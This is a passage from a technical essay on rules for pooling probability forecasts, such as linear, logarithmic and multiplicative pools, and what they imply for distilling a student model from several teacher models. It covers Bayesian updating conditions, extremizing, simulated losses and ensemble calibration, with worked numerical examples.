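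The theorem also rules out weights that vary with the event, which a developer might want for teachers with different expertise. Suppose the developer trusts teacher 1 about A and teacher 2 about B in the running example. A and B then each get a probability of 0.80, for a total of 1.6. Routing has the same problem if it sends "Is it A?" to one teacher and "Is it B?" to the other.

### Updating on evidence

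A Bayesian updates on evidence by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that outcome were true), then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose again that "I don't know" stands for "neither A nor B", and that the new evidence is twice as probable if A is true as if it is not. The table shows how the pooled probability of A depends on who updates and when.

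| Rule | Pool, then update | Update both teachers, then pool | Update only teacher 1, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Pointwise minimum | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

*External Bayesianity*, which Madansky proposed in 1964, requires the first two columns of numbers to match. If everyone learns the same thing, it should not matter whether the group pools before or after learning it. The logarithmic pool passes because the likelihood L enters the pool once per teacher, each time raised to that teacher's weight, and the weights sum to one:

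L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ = L.

In the multiplicative pool every weight is one, so two teachers who update on the same evidence count it twice.

Elkin and Pettigrew list the multiplicative rules as externally Bayesian, but their version of the condition covers only evidence that rules outcomes out. Such evidence has likelihoods of zero and one, which stay the same when they are squared by multiplying two updated distributions. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) uses the general condition and derives from it that the weights must sum to one. The plain product fails because it gives each distribution a weight of one.

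Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for obtaining prior distributions from language models and combining them, recommends logarithmic pooling partly on the grounds that it is the only externally Bayesian rule, without stating those conditions. Dietrich and List point out that external Bayesianity and unanimity also allow a logarithmic pool whose weights depend on the teachers' distributions, provided the weights stay the same when all the teachers update on the same evidence. They consider the extra axioms that exclude such rules technical and not compelling in themselves. In distillation, a weight based on a teacher's entropy usually changes when that teacher updates, and the pool is then no longer externally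 Bayesian.

*Individualwise Bayesianity* requires that when only one teacher has some evidence, the group ends up with the same distribution whether that teacher uses it privately before pooling or shares it afterwards. The "pool, then update" column must therefore match the "update only teacher 1" column. Dietrich and List introduced this condition and proved that only the multiplicative pools satisfy it, if every teacher gives every outcome a positive probability.

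Their proof starts from a group in which every teacher reports a uniform distribution. Call the pool of these reports p₀. A teacher who moves from the uniform distribution to p₁ has in effect updated on evidence with likelihood p₁, so the condition requires the pool to become p₀ × p₁, rescaled. Moving the other teachers one at a time gives

t(x) = p₀(x) × p₁(x) × … × pₙ(x) / Z.

A uniform p₀ gives the plain product, which makes sense if the teachers have no background information in common. If n teachers share a prior p, *Bayesian group belief* (Dietrich, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to show that p₀ is proportional to 1/p^(n−1), assuming that the teachers' evidence is independent given the true outcome. The evidence cancels out, so pooling requires only the prior and each teacher's current probabilities. This is useful when the teachers are neural networks, because their probabilities are far easier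 to obtain than the evidence behind them, although their priors may be hard to find.

A rule can't satisfy both updating conditions. When one teacher updates on evidence with likelihood L, the pool gains a factor of L raised to that teacher's weight. Individualwise Bayesianity therefore needs every weight to be one, while external Bayesianity needs the weights to sum to one. External Bayesianity applies when the teachers have the same evidence, and individualwise Bayesianity applies when they have separate evidence. Whether the evidence is shared also determines how confident the pool should be.

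The linear pool satisfies neither, and Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how that can cost money. A company's board averages its members' probabilities. Half the members give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, the other half give the reverse, and all of them consider the two factories independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives that a probability of 5/9, so the board buys the bet. The anvil factory then fails. The broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The members' average probability for that is 1/2, so the board buys again. It has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet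 at the same price that paid $37,000 if the balloon factory succeeded too, and the board would have lost the same amount.

The board loses because the average of its members' original distributions implies a 5/9 chance that balloons succeed if anvils fail, but once anvils have failed, the members' updated probabilities average 1/2. A student can learn the same inconsistency from averaged targets. For example, the target might be 1/2 for the probability that anvils fail and 5/18 for the probability that anvils fail and balloons succeed. Dividing 5/18 by 1/2 shows that the student should give balloons a 5/9 chance of success once it reads that anvils have failed, but the averaged target for that question is 1/2.

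### Independent events

Suppose teacher 1 gives each of two events a probability of 0.9, teacher 2 gives each of them 0.1, and both consider the events independent. Teacher 1 therefore gives 0.81 to both events happening, and teacher 2 gives 0.01. The linear pool averages these probabilities, so it gives each event 0.5 and both together 0.41. If the events were independent in the pool, both together would get 0.25, so averaging has created a correlation that neither teacher believes in.

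If two teachers both treat two events as independent, averaging their distributions with positive weights preserves that independence only if the teachers agree on the probability of at least one of the events. Elkin and Pettigrew give this theorem, which comes from work by Laddaga and by Lehrer and Wagner.

Whether the correlation is a mistake depends on what the average means. If one teacher is right about both events and the developer doesn't know which, then learning that one event has happened should raise the weight on teacher 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the other event should rise to 0.82, which is what the pooled probability of 0.41 for both events implies. But a student trained only on separate questions about each event sees a target of 0.5 for each, so it can't learn the 0.41 from those targets.

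The logarithmic pool does better in this case. The four combinations of the two events have equal geometric means, so each gets 0.25 and the events stay independent. The multiplicative pool gives the same result. But neither rule preserves independence in general, because disagreements about finer details affect both. For example, if one person thinks a six-sided die is fair, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. A second person gives 2 and 4 the same combined probability as the first person does, but thinks 2 is nine times as likely as 4. They agree about the other faces, so the events are independent for the second person too. In the equally weighted logarithmic pool, a six, the only face that is both even and a multiple of three, gets 0.173, while independence would require 0.166.

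Russell and colleagues use a similar die, which they credit to Wagner, to question the condition. The second person's independence is an accident of the numbers, and it is hard to see why a group should care about keeping it. Dietrich and List likewise argue that a pool should preserve only independence that reflects the causal structure of the events. Elkin and Pettigrew take the loss of independence more seriously, and cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that it exposes a group to bets on which it is sure to lose. Both pools are ordinary probability distributions, though, and simultaneous bets priced from one distribution can't guarantee a loss, so the group is exposed only if it also prices some bets in another way, for instance as if the events were still independent.

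### Votes on linked questions

Majority voting can produce contradictory answers. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes an expert committee that considers three questions: whether atmospheric carbon dioxide is above a critical threshold, whether exceeding that threshold makes Arctic summers ice-free, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. Anyone who answers yes to the first two must answer yes to the third. Suppose three annotators answer as follows.

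| | Above the threshold? | Does exceeding it make summers ice-free? | Are summers ice-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Share of yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The majority labels are inconsistent even though each annotator's answers are consistent, so a student trained on those labels learns to accept both premises and deny the conclusion that follows from them. The vote shares are coherent because they average three coherent sets of answers. If each premise has a probability of 2/3, both must hold with a probability of at least 1/3, and the conclusion's vote share is exactly 1/3.

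Contradictions of this kind need at least three linked statements. Majorities can't accept two statements that contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one voter, who would have to accept both. But if three statements are contradictory only when taken together, a majority can accept each one without any single voter accepting all three.

Other voting rules don't solve the problem. Dietrich and List show that eventwise independence and respect for unanimous certainty lead to the linear pool when the opinions are probabilities, but to dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything, when the opinions are yes/no answers to suitably linked questions. Averaging suggests why, since a weighted average of zeros and ones is guaranteed to be zero or one only if a single voter has all the weight. In their 2014 review, they add that Bradley and Wagner found a similar result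 for probabilities restricted to a finite grid, such as multiples of 0.1, so rounding the targets can bring the problem back.

*Premise-based pooling* gives up eventwise independence for some of the questions. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2013), the group pools only its opinions on basic events, the premises, and the results constrain its opinions on all other events. In the climate example, the annotators would vote on the first two questions and deduce that summers are ice-free. The labels would then be consistent, even though two of the three annotators rejected the conclusion.

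The same approach works for probabilities. To find the probability of rain and heat together, the group pools its probabilities for rain and for heat separately, then combines the two results using an estimate of how rain and heat are correlated. For the teachers at 0.9 and 0.1, each event gets a pooled probability of 0.5. Since both teachers consider the events independent, the probability of both together is 0.25 instead of 0.41. Dietrich and List prove that if the premises are logically linked in certain ways, the pool must still be linear on the premises, with the same weights for each premise.

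Choosing the premises is difficult because no formal criterion separates basic events from the rest. Dietrich and List suggest counting an event as basic if a natural language expresses it in a sentence that isn't built from other sentences with words such as "and" or "or". Voting on closely linked premises also leads back to dictatorship. The method therefore suits open-ended text less than tasks with an agreed structure, such as a grading rubric in which separate checks determine the overall verdict.

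### Which conditions matter?

Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can treat all teachers alike, treat all outcomes alike, keep each outcome's probability when the teachers agree on it, and give the same result whether the group pools before or after ruling out an outcome. The running example is symmetric between A and B, so equal treatment gives them the same pooled probability. Both teachers give "neither" 0.19, so the pool must be (0.405, 0.405, 0.19). If the group then rules out B, the probability of A rises to 0.68. If the teachers instead rule out B before pooling, they give A probabilities of 0.81 and 0.05, so those two reports must also pool to 0.68. But the same two reports can come from teachers who initially agreed that A had a probability of 0.049 and disagreed symmetrically about B and "neither". The same reasoning then requires the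 reports to pool to 0.09 rather than 0.68. The linear pool avoids this contradiction by failing the updating condition, and the logarithmic pool avoids it by changing probabilities on which everyone agrees.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is justified procedurally but not epistemically. It represents the members fairly, since the group's probability for each event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event (eventwise independence). It is also easy to carry out, and nobody can change the probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events. But it doesn't combine the members' evidence correctly, and Dietrich and List think giving more weight to the better experts won't fix that. They also doubt that fairness requires eventwise independence for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where the group's probability could reasonably depend on what the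 members think about snow and about wind.

Elkin and Pettigrew reply that the updating condition should not hold the weights fixed. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When the newspaper reports that it won, the one who expected this deserves more weight. Raiffa (1968) showed that the linear pool updates correctly if each teacher's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that teacher gave to the evidence. In the running example, when evidence rules out B, averaging the updated teachers with equal weights gives A a probability of 0.43, whereas pooling before updating gives 0.68. Teacher 1 had given "not B" a probability of 0.99 and teacher 2 had given it 0.20, so the new weights are 0.83 and 0.17, and averaging with these weights also gives 0.68. The reply is convincing for someone who is unsure which teacher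 to believe, but it helps a developer only if the training procedure changes the weights, which a procedure with a fixed weight per teacher does not do.

*On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew, 2016) also defends the linear pool on epistemic grounds. It measures inaccuracy with a continuous, strictly proper score, so each member expects their own distribution to be more accurate than any other. If the pool is not a weighted average of the members' distributions, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. If the pool is a weighted average, the members never all expect some other distribution to be at least as accurate. In the running example, under the quadratic score, both teachers expect the linear pool to score 0.31 points worse than their own distribution and the logarithmic pool 0.47 points worse.

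*A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) also defends averaging with a betting argument. In the running example, for instance, a group that adopts the logarithmic pool would pay up to 0.52 for a bet that returns 1 if neither A nor B is true, although both members value the bet at 0.19. But betting arguments count against both pools, because averaging can lead a group into a sequence of bets that is sure to lose, and logarithmic pooling can lead it into a single bet that every member considers bad.

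Pettigrew limits his conclusion to pools that summarise the members' opinions, not the knowledge spread among them. He imagines two historians working in different archives. A controversial theory is certainly true if each archive contains a particular document. Each historian has found one document and doubts that the other has turned up, so both consider the theory improbable. A summary of their opinions should therefore give the theory a low probability, even though together they have enough evidence to establish it. Limiting the conclusion to summaries of opinion removes much of the apparent conflict with Dietrich and List, whose epistemic standard is that the pool should reflect the relevant evidence.

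The logarithmic pool has an advantage if the result should match what a Bayesian would conclude from learning every member's opinion. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) shows that logarithmic pooling can do this in non-trivial cases, whereas linear pooling is known to be unable to do so when the members share a prior. For example, suppose four outcomes start out equally likely, one teacher rules out the first and another rules out the last. The logarithmic pool correctly gives 1/2 to each of the two remaining outcomes, while the linear pool still gives 1/6 to each excluded outcome.

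The axioms alone don't settle which rule to train on. Flouro and Chadwick, who wrote their five axioms for distillation, need an additional assumption to single out averaging. Tammet and colleagues object more generally that axioms describe a rule's formal properties, but don't determine whether the rule is correct for the way the reports arose or how much harm a wrong choice would do. For instance, averaging fails external Bayesianity when the weights are fixed, but it is still correct when the reports reflect different readings of an ambiguous question.

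## When is a pooled probability too cautious or too confident?

The right pooled probability depends on whether the teachers share their evidence, as with Dietrich and List's experts who all report 0.9. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random, so it has a 1/2 probability of being the two-headed one. Two forecasters each see a flip of that coin land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that it was picked rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and each forecaster correctly reports 2/3.

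Suppose two overseers each start at even odds, see a coin flip that doubles the odds, and report 2/3. If they saw the same flip, they share one piece of evidence, and the pooled probability should stay at 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the pooled probability should be 4/5. In both cases, averaging gives 2/3 and multiplying gives 4/5. The reports are the same either way, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both cases.

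Teachers often share part of their evidence. Suppose the two forecasters watch one flip together and each sees another in private. If all three flips land heads, each forecaster reports 4/5, but the three flips together put the odds at 8:1, a probability of 8/9. Averaging the reports gives 4/5, which is too low. Multiplying them gives 16/17, which is too high because it counts the shared flip twice.

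### Correcting for what the teachers share

Multiplying also counts a shared prior twice, which matters unless the prior is even. For a yes/no question with prior π and reported odds o₁ and o₂, the correction that Tammet and colleagues use is

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

This is the yes/no form of the prior correction in *Bayesian group belief*. Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.3 and two teachers with independent evidence both raise it to 0.5. The plain product leaves the probability at 0.5, but the correct answer is 0.7, because each teacher found evidence in favour. The error grows with the number of teachers. If ten teachers have no evidence and report the base rate of 0.3, their product is about 0.0002.

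The same correction works for shared evidence. Let s be the odds given only the prior and the shared evidence. If the teachers' private evidence is independent given the true answer, the combined odds are o₁ × o₂ / s. In the three-flip example, this gives 4 × 4 / 2 = 8, which is correct. Finding s is difficult. When two specialists are fine-tuned copies of one base model, the base model's odds are a natural estimate of s, but the correction is only as accurate as that estimate.

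### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever at least two forecasts with positive weight differ. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the base rate.

Suppose the prior is even and two teachers each see an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Each teacher reports 0.8 or 0.2, and each is calibrated. When both report 0.8, their average is 0.8, but the event happens 94% of the time. When both report 0.2, their average is 0.2, but the event happens 6% of the time. The average is right only when the teachers disagree, in which case it is 0.5.

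Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extend the theorem to forecasts of any numerical quantity. The proof compares squared errors. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let E stand for the average over many cases. Any calibrated forecast X satisfies

E[(Y − X)²] = E[Y²] − E[X²].

For a linear pool L of calibrated teachers X₁, …, Xₙ, expanding the square gives an extra term:

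E[(Y − L)²] = E[Y²] − E[L²] − Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²].

The extra sum is positive whenever two teachers with positive weight sometimes differ, so the pool can't satisfy the first equation and can't be calibrated. Its mean squared error is also smaller than its probabilities imply. In the example, the actual error is 0.131, while the implied error is 0.189.

Satopää and Ungar explain the result in terms of information. A calibrated teacher who knows nothing always reports the base rate, and one who knows everything always reports 0 or 1, so calibrated forecasts vary more as they use more information. A pooled forecast that used all the teachers' information would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed teacher's forecast. A weighted average never varies more than that teacher's forecast, and it varies less unless all the weight is on that teacher or on others who always give the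 same forecast. Medians tend to reduce variation too.

The theorem doesn't apply to averaging over the interpretations of an ambiguous question, because a teacher who considers only one isn't calibrated on the question as asked.

It also doesn't apply when teachers are overconfident, because averaging pulls the pooled probability towards the middle and can cancel some of their error. This may help explain why simple averages do well in practice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1993 judgment by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more elaborate methods, then discusses the theoretical results against the linear pool.

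### Extremizing

Forecasters correct underconfidence by *extremizing*, or pushing a pooled forecast further from the middle. Ranjan and Gneiting do this by passing the linear pool through an adjustable curve based on the beta distribution. Another common method multiplies the teachers' average log-odds by a factor γ. With n teachers, γ = 1 gives the logarithmic pool and γ = n gives the multiplicative pool. For a target with many outcomes, the equivalent method raises the logarithmic pool's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, which is the same as lowering the temperature.

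The "middle" should be the base rate and not 1/2. Satopää and Ungar describe a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have on balance seen evidence for rain, so extremizing should raise the forecast. Pushing it away from 1/2 would lower it. If b is the log-odds of the base rate and m is the teachers' average log-odds, the corrected formula is

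pooled log-odds = b + γ(m − b).

If the teachers have independent evidence, γ should be the number of teachers, which gives the multiplicative pool with the prior correction. If they all have the same evidence, γ should be 1.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model the cases in between. They treat everything that determines an event as a pool of small pieces of evidence, some for it and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their shares in common. The forecasts are calibrated, so any differences come from what each forecaster has seen. The model uses probit scores, which behave much like log-odds: the probit score of p is the point on a standard bell curve with area p to its left. For N forecasters, the best pool multiplies the average probit score by

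g√(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ].

For two forecasters who each see 30% of the evidence, the factor is 1 if they see the same evidence, 1.44 if they share half of what they see, and 2.65 if they share none. If both report 2/3, the pooled probabilities are 0.67, 0.73 and 0.87. The 0.87 is higher than the 4/5 in the coin example because these two forecasters have together seen 60% of the evidence that decides the event, which leaves less unseen evidence that could overturn their view.

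One can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts alone, because well-informed forecasters report more extreme probabilities and forecasters with similar evidence report similar ones. This assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. An overconfident teacher also reports extreme probabilities, so the method would overestimate how much that teacher knows.

Satopää and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of 123 events by 44 top forecasters from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The mean squared error was 0.132 for the plain average, 0.128 for averaged log-odds and 0.123 for their model. Always forecasting the overall frequency would have scored 0.152. The gains are small, and they present the test as an illustration, not a full evaluation. They also note that forecasts averaged across a team of these top forecasters often need little or no extremizing, probably because the members are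 well informed and share what they know. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds would seem to need little extremizing for the same reason.

Satopää and Ungar simulated five forecasters predicting a number and found that extremizing helped much less when the forecasters' information overlapped heavily. With no overlap, the plain average had a mean squared error of 0.72, and extremizing a weighted average by a fitted factor of 5.0 reduced the error to 0.20, almost the best possible. With heavy overlap, the plain average had an error of 0.83, and extremizing by a fitted factor of 1.3 reduced it only to 0.78, while the best possible was 0.68. In the second case, one forecaster's information was known to all the others. The best rule added the other four forecasts and subtracted that forecaster's three times, so that the shared information counted only once. Extremizing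 an average with non-negative weights can't produce that rule, because it can't subtract a forecast.

The pattern was similar in real data on the strength of concrete. Extremizing reduced the squared error of the average of two regression models by 14% when the models used different measurements, and by 4% when they shared half their measurements.

### How much is safe when the overlap is unknown?

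A developer may not know how much evidence the teachers share. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) look for the pooling rule with the best guarantee across many possible kinds of overlap. They measure how much a rule reduces squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone who knew all the experts' evidence could achieve.

Without assumptions about the experts' evidence, no pooling rule can guarantee anything. Suppose two experts each see a different random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert can only report a probability of 1/2, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume a form of diminishing returns, where an expert's evidence is less useful the more evidence one already has.

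Under this condition, averaging two experts' forecasts guarantees 0.706 of the possible improvement, while choosing an expert at random guarantees 0.5. No rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than averaging does. If the prior is known, moving the average so that it is 1.292 times as far from the prior raises the guarantee to 0.760, which is also the best possible. In the two-coin example, this adjustment gives a probability of 0.715, which is between the correct answers for one shared flip (2/3) and for separate flips (4/5).

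The recommended extremizing factor rises with the number of experts but never exceeds √3 (about 1.73). If the experts have independent evidence, a factor as large as the number of experts can be right, but if they all share the same evidence, that factor would make the pooled probability far too confident. Guarantees also weaken as the group grows. For seven experts, extremizing guarantees only 0.314 and averaging 0.248.

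These factors multiply the distance between the average and the prior, not the log-odds. With a prior of 0.5 and an average of 0.95, the result would be 1.08, so a developer would have to cap it at 1. The cap doesn't weaken the guarantee, which is about squared error. But if a student matched a target of exactly 1 and the answer turned out to be no, its cross-entropy loss would be infinite, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the usual training loss.

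### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues simulated several "worlds", each with a known mechanism that generates the outcome and two reports about it. They calculated the correct probability in each world, then measured each rule's loss from departing from it over 100,000 rounds. The table gives this loss in bits per round. A student that matched the pooled target exactly would have this much extra cross-entropy on the true outcomes.

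| How the reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely readings of a question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, even prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, but each report doubles the justified log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the world with independent evidence, small losses compound over repeated bets. After 100 rounds, a gambler who bet according to the average would have about 1/478 as much money as one who bet according to the correct probabilities.

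In the third world, both teachers are overconfident by the same factor. Averaging their log-odds halves each one and adds the halves, which corrects the overconfidence and combines the evidence in one step. The linear pool also does fairly well there, which fits the idea that averaging can offset overconfidence.

The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst loss of the three rules in the table, but its loss of only 0.002 with ambiguous questions depends on the reports in that simulation, which all lay between 0.15 and 0.90. In that range, arithmetic and geometric averages are close. If the two readings had probabilities of 0.01 and 0.60, the correct pooled probability would be 0.305, but the logarithmic pool would give 0.11, a loss of 0.20 bits. Language models often give an answer a probability near zero, so the choice between arithmetic and logarithmic pooling could matter much more in distillation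 than it does in the table.

When the prior was 0.3 instead of 0.5, the uncorrected product lost 0.056 bits per round because it counted the prior twice. The paper describes the product as too high in this case, but by the paper's own formula it is too low, because counting a prior below one half twice lowers the result.

Partial overlap was harder to correct. In one setting, both teachers saw the same signal, which was right 80% of the time, and each also saw a private signal that was right 75% of the time. The best single multiplier for both teachers' log-odds was 0.6, between the 0.5 that suits identical evidence and the 1 that suits independent evidence, but using it still lost 0.044 bits per round.

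Most of that loss comes from cases in which the shared signal points one way and both private signals point the other. When the shared signal favours yes in these cases, its odds are 4:1 and each private signal's odds are 1:3. Each teacher therefore reports odds of 4:3, a probability of 0.57. Combining all the evidence gives odds of 4:9, a probability of 0.31. Both teachers lean towards yes when the answer is probably no, and a rule that only strengthens or weakens their shared leaning can't reverse it. The formula o₁ × o₂ / s gives the correct odds, but it requires knowing what the shared signal was.

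Teachers may also differ in how well calibrated they are. When one teacher doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, weights of 1/2 and 2 recovered the correct probability, but no single weight for both did. This is a reason to calibrate each teacher separately before pooling.

All of these pools give the wrong probability if the teachers' numbers describe different events. For example, if two programs pass a test with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8 and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 0.86. When Tammet and colleagues simulated this case, the linear and logarithmic pools each lost 0.214 bits per round, and the multiplicative pool lost 0.269.

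The simulations confirm the derivations and show how large the errors can be under the chosen conditions, but not which conditions are common in practice. They cover two sources and yes/no questions. Tammet and colleagues assume that the mechanism and its parameters are known, whereas a developer would have to estimate them from data. They also don't train a student on the pooled probabilities.

### Why accuracy can hide the difference

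With two teachers and a yes/no question, the linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools always give the same answer if the rule is to answer yes above 1/2. The average exceeds 1/2 when p₁ + p₂ > 1. The multiplicative pool exceeds 1/2 when

p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which also simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1. The logarithmic pool compares the square roots of the same two products, so it gives the same answer again. All three rules therefore have identical accuracy on every possible dataset of this kind, even when one is calibrated and the others are not.

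With three teachers, the linear pool can have a different top answer from the logarithmic and multiplicative pools. If the teachers give one of two outcomes probabilities of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.20, the linear pool gives it 0.48, the logarithmic pool 0.67 and the multiplicative pool 0.89. The multiplicative pool is a sharpened version of the equally weighted logarithmic pool, so those two always have the same top answer, however many teachers or outcomes there are. A developer therefore can't choose between them using a benchmark that scores only the most probable answer.

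The differences between the pools reappear when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that decides whether to release an answer or send it to a human reviewer. Releasing a faulty answer incurs a loss of 1 and a review incurs a loss of c, so the system should ask for a review when the probability of a fault is above c. At c = 0.5, the three pools again led to the same decisions. At c = 0.2, with independent evidence, using a mismatched pool raised the avoidable loss from 0.165 to 0.182 per answer, about 10%. With ambiguous questions, the average had the lowest loss and the multiplicative pool had a higher loss at both c = 0.2 and c = 0.8.

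For example, suppose two teachers with independent evidence and an even prior each put the probability of a fault at 0.3. Averaging leaves it at 0.3, so at c = 0.2 the system sends the answer for review. But the correct probability is 0.16, so the system should release the answer. The choice of pooling rule therefore matters for a student that abstains below some level of confidence, even if it doesn't change the student's accuracy.

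### Learning from peers one at a time

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) defend the multiplicative rule for someone who learns the opinions of equally competent peers. Their argument is about the order in which the opinions arrive.

When someone averages their probability with one peer's at a time, the result depends on the order. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner raises this as a problem for the view that people should move towards their peers' opinions. Someone at 0.4 who meets a peer at 0.6 and then one at 0.8 moves to 0.5 and then to 0.65. If they meet the same peers in the opposite order, they move to 0.6 and stay there. The multiplicative rule ends at 0.8 in either order. On a single question, someone who averages can avoid the problem by keeping count of the peers so far and giving them all equal weight. This is harder when the peers give opinions on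 different, related questions.

Pettigrew and Weisberg consider what happens when a new opinion about one question affects beliefs about others. Suppose a peer's report changes your probability for E to x. *Jeffrey conditionalization*, a standard way to update on uncertain evidence, then changes your probability for any related claim H to

P(H | E) × x + P(H | not E) × (1 − x).

For example, you might think that E and F each have a probability of 0.5, with an 80% chance that they are both true or both false. One peer gives E a probability of 0.9, and another gives F a probability of 0.1. If you average your opinion with each report and update your other beliefs each time, your final probability for E is 0.56 if you hear the report on E first and 0.64 if you hear the report on F first. With the multiplicative rule, it is 0.76 in either order.

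Under the multiplicative rule, the order of the reports doesn't matter because each one multiplies your odds by a fixed amount. A report of 0.9 always multiplies the odds of E by 9, whatever you believed beforehand. Under averaging, the size of the change depends on your current opinion, which earlier reports have already altered. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the multiplicative rule is the only standard pooling rule that always makes the order irrelevant in this setting. Linear, geometric and harmonic pooling all fail, as does any other alternative with four minimal properties they share.

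Multiplication also gives a sensible result when a peer has no evidence. If your probability is 0.9 and the peer, who has an even prior, reports 0.5, multiplication leaves your probability at 0.9, while averaging lowers it to 0.7.

The main objection is double counting. Multiplying your odds by 9 treats the peer's report as new evidence that is nine times as likely if E is true as if it is false. If you and the peer read the same article, you have already counted that evidence. Similarly, someone at 2/3 who hears a peer report 2/3 moves to 4/5, and hearing the same report again moves them to 8/9, which is wrong even though the order of the reports doesn't affect the result.

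Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the same danger with medical tests. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test is ten times as likely for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't, so one positive result raises the probability to about 1%. A second positive result raises it to about 9% if the tests are independent. If the second test is positive whenever the first one is, the probability should stay at about 1%.

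Independence from order is therefore a good reason to multiply only when each report brings separate evidence. Tammet and colleagues give a case in which the logarithmic pool is more cautious. A model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one evaluation and 18 of 20 in another. With a flat prior, each evaluation gives a distribution over the model's true failure rate. Multiplying these distributions gives the result for 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is correct if the evaluations used different tasks. The logarithmic pool gives the result for 15 failures in 20. Both distributions peak at 75%, but the logarithmic pool's is wider, which avoids double counting when nobody knows how many tasks the evaluations shared.

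## Does a student distilled from an ensemble inherit the pool's confidence?

A student's confidence depends on how pooling changes the confidence of the teacher networks and how much of the pooled distribution the student learns. A network's confidence is the probability it gives its top answer. Researchers usually compare confidence with accuracy using the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. An ECE of 5% means that confidence is too high or too low by about five percentage points on average.

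### Averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

Early studies of ensembles found that averaging the networks' probabilities improved both accuracy and calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) showed that the calibration gain depends on the networks being overconfident before averaging. The table gives their results for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They calibrated with *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a network's logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it.

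| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

The fourth row is an instance of the theorem that a linear pool of calibrated teachers is underconfident. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give a short argument for the classifier case. No network gives the ensemble's top answer more probability than it gives its own top answer, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must be underconfident.

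In the table, the calibrated networks' average confidence is within 2.1 points of 70.8%, so the ensemble's confidence is at most 72.9%. Its accuracy is 78.4%, so its ECE is at least 5.5%. Disagreement between the networks lowers the ensemble's confidence further.

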